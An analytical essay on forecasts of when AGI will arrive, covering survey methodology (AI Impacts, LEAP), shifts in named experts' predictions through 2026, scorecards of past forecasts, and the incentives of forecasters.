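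AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. The survey's title describes their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that estimates moved earlier again. The 2023 median estimate of 2047 is still the one in general use, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, cites it.

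### Every task and every occupation

The 2023 respondents put the automation of all occupations 69 years after the arrival of machines that outperform people at every task. Taken literally, this makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

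The two dates come from different respondents, but AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap. Most of it must be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a change in wording.

Earlier questions are probably one reason the occupations group gave later dates. People in that group first gave dates for particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a priest or a nursery teacher will probably give a later date for all occupations than someone who has only thought about "tasks" in general. The word "occupation" may also make people think about when employers would actually replace their staff, even though they were told to consider only feasibility.

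Neither date is clearly right. Asking about occupations prompts people to consider hard cases, which usually improves a forecast, but it may also draw their attention to jobs that people will keep doing for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. The gap shows that many respondents had no firm date in mind, because otherwise they would have given roughly the same one under either wording.

Both questions are also too demanding for the milestones that matter most in the debate about language models, because they require machines that can do physical work such as fitting a boiler or performing surgery. A researcher who expects AI to match people at all mental work by 2032, but thinks robots will take until 2060, would answer 2060.

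Wording doesn't always matter this much. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Grace writes that four versions of the 2023 question about outcomes as bad as human extinction got similar answers, with a median of 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. The 69-year gap between two versions of a question about dates looks more serious because the survey's method doesn't produce such gaps everywhere.

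### How individual answers become one date

The 50% dates in the table come from probability distributions fitted to the survey responses, not from the median of dates that respondents wrote down. AI Impacts gave some respondents three probabilities and asked for the years, and gave others three years and asked for the probabilities, so each person supplied three points on a curve. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst must fit a full distribution to each response and combine the distributions, and that both steps involve judgement.

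In 2023 Grace and colleagues fitted gamma distributions, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, and averaged them. If F_i(t) is the probability that respondent i's curve gives to the milestone by year t, the combined forecast from n respondents is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

and the published date is the year in which F reaches 50%.

The fitting step matters most for late dates. Suppose a respondent gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 40. A gamma curve that assumes the same small chance every year fits these answers well and reaches 50% after 124 years. A lognormal curve fits equally well, to within a percentage point of each answer, but reaches 50% after 171 years. The respondent's answers give no reason to prefer either curve. A date like 2116, more than 90 years after the survey, probably depends a good deal on this kind of extrapolation,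 while 2047 depends on it much less.

Averaging the probabilities also gives a different result from taking the median person's view. If three researchers put the chance by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%, the average is 50%, but the middle researcher's median date is later than 2047. The difference is larger for early years. Grace and colleagues found a combined 10% chance of machines that outperform people at every task by 2027. That could mean that most researchers gave it about 10%, or that one in nine gave it 90% and the rest gave it nothing. AI Impacts says that individuals disagreed a lot, so the actual spread of answers was probably between these extremes, and 10% by 2027 was not necessarily a typical opinion even in 2023.

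### LEAP's AGI date

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as about 60 superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, and some 1,400 members of the public. Panelists put more effort into their answers than most survey respondents. In the first three waves, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and participants wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

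The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The standard is how people performed in 2025, so it won't rise if AI makes professionals better at their jobs. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

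Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median estimate was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Since the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, it is earlier than the overall median. To get the overall probability by a given year, one multiplies by 0.8:

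| By the end of | Experts, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Experts, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. If the conditional probability rises evenly over those years, that happens in about 2057. This date is approximate because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same people. It is the LEAP date to compare with forecasts that don't assume AGI will arrive. The superforecasters' overall median must also be later than 2047.

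LEAP's milestone is easier than AI Impacts' in several ways. It excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the system cost more than a person. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress, yet their date is later than AI Impacts' 2047. This is partly because a laboratory demonstration would count for AI Impacts, while LEAP requires a product on sale that a majority of the panel accepts as qualifying. The exchange between Huang and Marcus over GPT-6 Astra suggests that experts could argue for years about a system that arguably qualifies. LEAP's panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower change than people who publish at machine learning conferences.

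### Experts and superforecasters

The three-year difference between the two groups is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% dates. It is still notable because superforecasters used to be much more doubtful than experts. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Experts gave a 45.5% chance, although no more than 15 of them answered.

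In the eighth wave, superforecasters were also more bullish than experts about METR's time horizons. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, whereas the median expert said 2030 and the public said 2037. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, about 2.4 doublings short of eight hours. At METR's recent pace of four months per doubling, closing that gap would take ten months. If the experts meant the middle of 2030, they expected a doubling every 21 months, far slower than anything in METR's record since 2019. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but that expectation, rather than a belief that language models lack some essential ability, probably explains part of their late AGI date.

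Even after allowing for the slowdown they expect, LEAP's experts put 20 years between eight-hour software tasks and AGI. They seem to agree with Tadepalli that progress from software to other professional work will be slow.

A superforecaster's record is good evidence of skill on similar questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites research showing that superforecasters stay accurate over several years of geopolitical tournaments. Those questions usually resolve within about a year, so the results don't show how accurate superforecasters are about the 2040s.

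The experts also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in LEAP's 2025 survey, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. OpenAI's agents solved one about a year later.

### An error in an earlier LEAP question

Before asking about AGI, LEAP described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario comes close to AGI. Panellists who expected much less progress by 2030 had no scenario that matched their view. Respondents often treat the options they are given as a guide to what is reasonable, so a range that starts near AGI could make them expect faster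 progress.

The question's scoring caused a separate problem. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality, but the institute at first reported their answers as if they were probabilities. One panellist might be sure that a quarter of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and the rest a slower one. Another might think there is a 25% chance of progress so rapid that everyone chooses it. Both could answer 25%, but only the second thinks rapid progress could be the panel's majority view. According to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out the error. The eighth wave's AGI question avoids this ambiguity by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel agrees.

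### Who answers

About six in seven of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 didn't take part. This does no harm if they hold the same views as those who did, but a modest difference in willingness can change the result a lot. Suppose a share p of all researchers expects AGI soon, and they are w times as likely as the others to answer. Their share among respondents is

$$\frac{w\,p}{w\,p + (1-p)}$$

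If people who expect AGI soon are 30% of the field but twice as likely as others to be sampled, they make up 46% of the sample. The April review of forecasting methods mentions the risk that surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to take AI Impacts' survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk. He did serve on the panel that wrote AAAI's report. If others made the same choices, AI Impacts' sample leans towards people who take AGI seriously, while AAAI's leans towards people who are weary of the topic.

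Where respondents work may also affect their forecasts. Of AAAI's respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with universities and 19% with corporate research, and about a fifth of the whole sample were students. Few of them are likely to have seen the leading companies' unreleased models. Employees of those companies know more about what is coming, but they also have money and reputations at stake, as SandboxAQ's executives do when they praise quantitative models. Surveys would be better if they reported the two groups' forecasts separately.

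### How old the answers are

Organisers need months to analyse and publish a survey, and journalists and other researchers go on citing it for years afterwards.

| Survey | When people answered | What they had not yet seen |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2022 | June to August 2022 | ChatGPT |
| AI Impacts 2023 | October 2023 | Reasoning models |
| AAAI | By spring 2025 | Olympiad gold in ordinary language |
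| LEAP, eighth wave | April and May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, the Navier–Stokes proof, METR's report on Anthropic |

Researchers asked today would not necessarily give a much earlier date. The dates given by AI Impacts' respondents barely changed in the six years to 2022, and LEAP's panellists have been changing their minds slowly. In the first and eighth waves, they rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over the nine months between those waves, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. In roughly the same period, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later by years and then earlier again.

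These small changes are easier to interpret than the 13-year jump in AI Impacts' series because the comparison covers only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so new recruits can't have caused the shift. If LEAP repeats its AGI question, the result will show how much the people who said 2050 in the spring changed their forecasts over the second half of 2026.

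## How named experts changed their dates and how forecasts scored

Survey medians show how far a group's forecast has moved but seldom why. Individual experts explain their dates in public, so readers can more easily tell whether they changed their minds about what language models can do or only about how long the remaining work will take.

### The disagreement at Davos

In January 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis compared their AGI forecasts in Davos. A year earlier, Amodei had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would do everything a person can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he still didn't think the prediction would be "that far off". He expected models that write code and do AI research to help build their successors, and guessed that a model might do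 "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Making chips and training models would still take time, but he found it very hard to see how the process could take longer than a few years.

Hassabis still estimated a 50% chance that by the end of the decade a system would have all the cognitive abilities people have, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists. In a later talk he said AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He thought models were weak at learning from a few examples, learning continually, remembering over long periods, and reasoning and planning. He also told Amodei that solving an existing conjecture is much easier than coming up with a good one.

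LeCun, who spoke separately, repeated his view that language models lack a world model and will never lead to human-level intelligence.

Amodei's and Hassabis's milestones are about equally demanding, since Nobel laureates also have to find good questions. They differ more about how to get there. Amodei relies on AI speeding up AI research, which would help supply whatever is missing. Hassabis agreed that this could speed up progress but doubted that it would work without people, especially in sciences where someone has to test each prediction by experiment.

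Press accounts made both positions look firmer than they were. Kahn reported Amodei as saying that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year, but omitted the "might" and "maybe" that appear in the transcript. Kahn also quoted Hassabis's estimate of "five to 10 years", which means 2031 to 2036 and fits poorly with a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030.

### Hassabis, Amodei and Legg

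Hassabis's expected date for AGI was about the same in October 2026 as in early 2025, although he gave a much longer estimate in between. In early 2025 he said three to five years, according to 80,000 Hours, which meant 2028 to 2030. In January 2026 he said "five to 10 years". In October 2026 the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that he expected AGI within two to three years, which meant late 2028 to late 2029, and was "updating nearer and nearer".

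Amodei's date has also barely changed. In early 2025 he expected "a country of geniuses in a data centre" by 2027 or 2028. Another range he gave starts in 2026, which is almost over.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has been the most consistent. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he gave human-level AGI a lognormal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. For any lognormal distribution,

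$$\text{median} = \left(\text{mode}\times\text{mean}^2\right)^{1/3}$$

Counting from 2011, the mode of Legg's forecast is 14 years and the mean is 17, so the median is about 15.9 years, or roughly 2027. On 25 November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He defines this as an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Hassabis, who works for the same company, sets a much higher standard, which is matching the best scientists and artists. Legg's forecast could therefore come true before AGI arrives by Hassabis's definition.

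### Why dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026

Many other people's dates swung back and forth. At the start of 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031. A year later they expected it in November 2033. 80,000 Hours gives several reasons for the delay. One is that models trained to reason about mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, got better at both but still couldn't reliably book a flight. Developers had hoped the training would also improve the models at messier jobs like this.

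More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' gains also seemed to come from running them for longer on each problem, and there weren't enough chips to make those runs another hundred times longer. Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might be only a millionth as efficient as pretraining. A rough calculation shows how the gap could be so large. A 100,000-token attempt graded only as right or wrong gives the model at most one bit of information, while the same length of ordinary text gives about 280,000 bits, at Chinchilla's 2.8 bits per token.

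The slowdown didn't come in 2026, though these were good reasons to expect one. 80,000 Hours had warned that companies usually find something new to scale when an old method runs out. Coding agents became useful around the end of 2025, and in November 2026 METR's report on Anthropic led many people to move their dates earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks much of this shift was a response to evidence people should have acted on months before. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and worries that others now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

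### Patel changes his mind about the route

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel left the clearest record of changing his mind. In June 2025 he gave 50/50 odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing missing receipts, and the same odds that it would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role by 2032 (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He thought the second ability, continual learning, was the main thing language models lacked. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next.

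One of the AI 2027 authors replied under the post with the group's usual argument that automated researchers would solve the problem much sooner. Patel rejected this argument in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calling it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's ability to learn would discover how to learn. He expected AGI "in the next decade or two".

By November 2026, Patel was predicting AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier in the year he would have said "at least the better part of a decade". Results in mathematics changed his mind. He had assumed that discovery needs a kind of learning that models lack, but models solved a Millennium problem without it. He thinks AI research suits them even better, because a laboratory only needs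 a method that works, even if it produces no beautiful theory. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, part of AI progress consists of combining existing ideas, which models do well.

Patel hasn't changed his opinion of the models themselves. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he considers them worse than people at almost everything and says that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. In a good objection on the same page, a reader named Cindy Wu argues that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answers that some measures already exist, such as the loss on unseen text or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for one task tend to work on others, and gives reasoning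 models as an example.

That example is weaker than he suggests. According to 80,000 Hours, developers could apply the training method to new jobs, but skill at mathematics did not carry over by itself, so somebody still had to build the new training tasks. Patel's date depends on AI doing most of that building too.

### Christiano, Karpathy, Sutskever and Sutton

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that turned language models into assistants, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an October 2023 interview with Patel, he gave a 15% chance by 2030, and 40% by 2040, of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures all of a star's energy output). In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. That is more than ten times his old estimate, which averaged about 2.5% a year.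 The milestones differ and the new figure is conditional, but this is still the largest shift toward an early date among these experts. His view of how AGI would arrive changed less than his date because, unlike Patel, he had long taken seriously a fast takeoff driven by automated research.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy*). Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions. Willison points out that by an agent Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern, which is a much higher standard than a program that can use tools. By January, according to The Decoder, he thought coding agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December. In February he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically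 work since", as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* recounts. He had changed his mind about the tools within months, but an agent that can code well is still not the employee he had described, so this doesn't show that he had given up his ten-year estimate.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, used to be one of the strongest believers in scaling. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, because models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away. That range starts in 2030, so his estimate is close to Hassabis's even though he thinks something fundamental is missing.

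Richard Sutton called language models a "dead end" in September 2025 because they learn from what people have written, not from the results of their own actions. In lectures a decade earlier, he gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Those dates don't depend on whether language models succeed, since a breakthrough in the kind of learning he favours would be consistent with them.

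| Expert | Dates, in order | Change in view of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2026–2027; "not far off" | None |
| Hassabis | 3–5 years; 50% by 2030; 2–3 years | None clear |
| Legg | Median of about 2027; 65% before 2028 | None clear |
| Christiano | 15% by 2030; one in three within a year | Little |
| Patel | 2032; "decade or two"; by 2030 | Automated research can supply what is missing |
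| Karpathy | A decade | Coding agents now work |
| Sutskever | 5–20 years | Scaling is no longer enough |
| Sutton | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | None |
| LeCun | At least a decade | None |

Patel's change is the most informative about the sceptics' argument. He still accepts its first step, that AGI needs an ability present models lack, but no longer accepts its second, that this ability will take a long time to arrive.

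### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd checked his own and other people's forecasts against eighteen months of results (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Several of the forecasts came from LEAP, the expert panel he joined in August 2025. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. The revenue figures are annualised.

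| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
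| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | about $65 billion |
| Leading AI companies' revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion (Todd) | Open, may be too high |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem | about 2054 (median researcher) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders expected progress a little faster than it came. Todd calculates that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done well. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

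The researchers gave the 2054 date in a December 2024 survey. They expected to wait about 29 years, but the answer came in 21 months. Todd also did badly. He gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027 because he thought solving problems with known answers might be much easier than finding something new. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the advance in mathematics, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy".

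Todd partly blames a simple mistake about percentages. He had treated a rise from 10% to 12% as the natural sequel to one from 2% to 4%, when steady progress would take the score from 10% to 20%. It helps to think in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. If the odds double every d months from a starting value of o₀, the score p after t months satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = o_0 \cdot 2^{\,t/d}$$

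If the odds of a correct answer double every three months, a score of 2% rises to 14% after nine months and 57% after eighteen. Progress can look slow for the first nine months and then like a breakthrough, even though the odds keep doubling at the same rate. On FrontierMath, the odds doubled about every two months between the end of 2025 and September 2026.

An older forecast also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Williams remains sceptical that superintelligence is near, but he thinks a responsible sceptic has to start by admitting this record.

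### The predictions that came too early

Optimists have a poor record when their predictions have fixed deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve well-known predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The four misses were that

- AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 (Geoffrey Hinton);
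- AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025 (Amodei);
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk);
- agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman).

Five results are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the ledger is a deliberate selection of the loudest claims. It also scores a prediction that is a few months late the same as one that is decades late, which partly explains why Todd, who measured the size of the errors, judged company leaders less harshly. Amodei's code prediction may be only a few months late. At Davos he said that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code themselves, but he was describing one AI company, not the whole software industry.

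Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, expected image recognition to replace radiologists. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, that Hinton has since admitted he was wrong. AI did become good at reading scans, but that is only part of a radiologist's job. A forecaster who sees AI pass a test in her own field can easily make the same mistake about a profession she knows less well.

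In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%. Revenue, however, grew faster than they had expected.

Sceptics have made bad predictions about business too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu examines a 2024 talk in which Zitron, a popular critic of the industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% the next year and 30% in the first half of 2026. In October 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), but that shortfall doesn't prove Zitron right. AI companies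 can beat superforecasters' expectations and still fall short of larger projections, and neither result is much evidence of when AGI will arrive.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Lifland and Mechanize could expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI. How much a score should change someone's date depends on how much likelier that score is if AGI comes soon. By Bayes' rule,

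$$\frac{P(\text{soon}\mid E)}{P(\text{late}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{soon})}{P(\text{late})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{soon})}{P(E\mid \text{late})}$$

where E is the benchmark result. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance. If a result is three times as likely in a world where AGI comes soon, her estimate should rise to 43%. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, because she always expected AI to do well on checkable problems, it should rise to just 23%.

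Most of the surprises on Todd's list (FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's software tasks and the Millennium problem) have answers that a program can test, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A forecaster who predicted all of them may have understood little more than how well reinforcement learning works when answers can be checked automatically. In December 2025 Patel wrote that models were getting more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue measures usefulness better than these results do, and it also grew faster than outsiders expected, but the lack of any large effect on GDP supports his point.

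The researchers overestimated the wait in mathematics about seventeenfold, but that error can't simply be applied to their AGI dates either. In 2023, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task in 24 years. Dividing that wait by seventeen gives a date in early 2025, when machines had not reached the milestone. The error is a good reason to distrust late dates, but it doesn't show how much earlier the true date is.

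Patel's example of doing a small business's taxes would be a more useful test than another benchmark. The job takes about a week, involves other people's delays and mistakes, and has no automatic checker, so errors may go unnoticed until the tax office objects. If, well before 2028, AI can do it reliably, the people who were right about mathematics will also have been right about a task closer to ordinary work.

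### Who gains from an early or late date

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to show that its progress is accelerating (invertedpassion, *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, 2026). In *Import AI 477* (2026), its co-founder Jack Clark acknowledges a conflict of this kind, describing himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people behind it. Karpathy acquired a similar interest in May, when he joined Anthropic's pretraining team (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). He made his remarks about coding agents before that, so they are better evidence than anything he says about Claude now.

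Workplace culture can influence forecasts, as money can. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, thinks the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any worry about AI, and recalls that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not occur when predicted. Employees who hear the same alarming forecast from every colleague may treat it as many independent forecasts, even if it started with one person.

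Self-interest doesn't explain every early date. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI laboratories should stop their work on new algorithms "right now". A board member who only wanted to promote OpenAI would be unlikely to ask it to stop its most valuable research, even though warnings about powerful AI can also serve as advertising.

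Sceptics have interests too. LeCun, Sutskever and Chollet all run companies whose investors are betting that today's methods need a replacement or a major addition. Critics such as Zitron have an audience that wants to hear that AI is failing. DeepMind and Anthropic both sell language models, yet at Davos DeepMind's Hassabis was more cautious than Anthropic's Amodei. Their shared commercial interest can't explain the difference between their dates.
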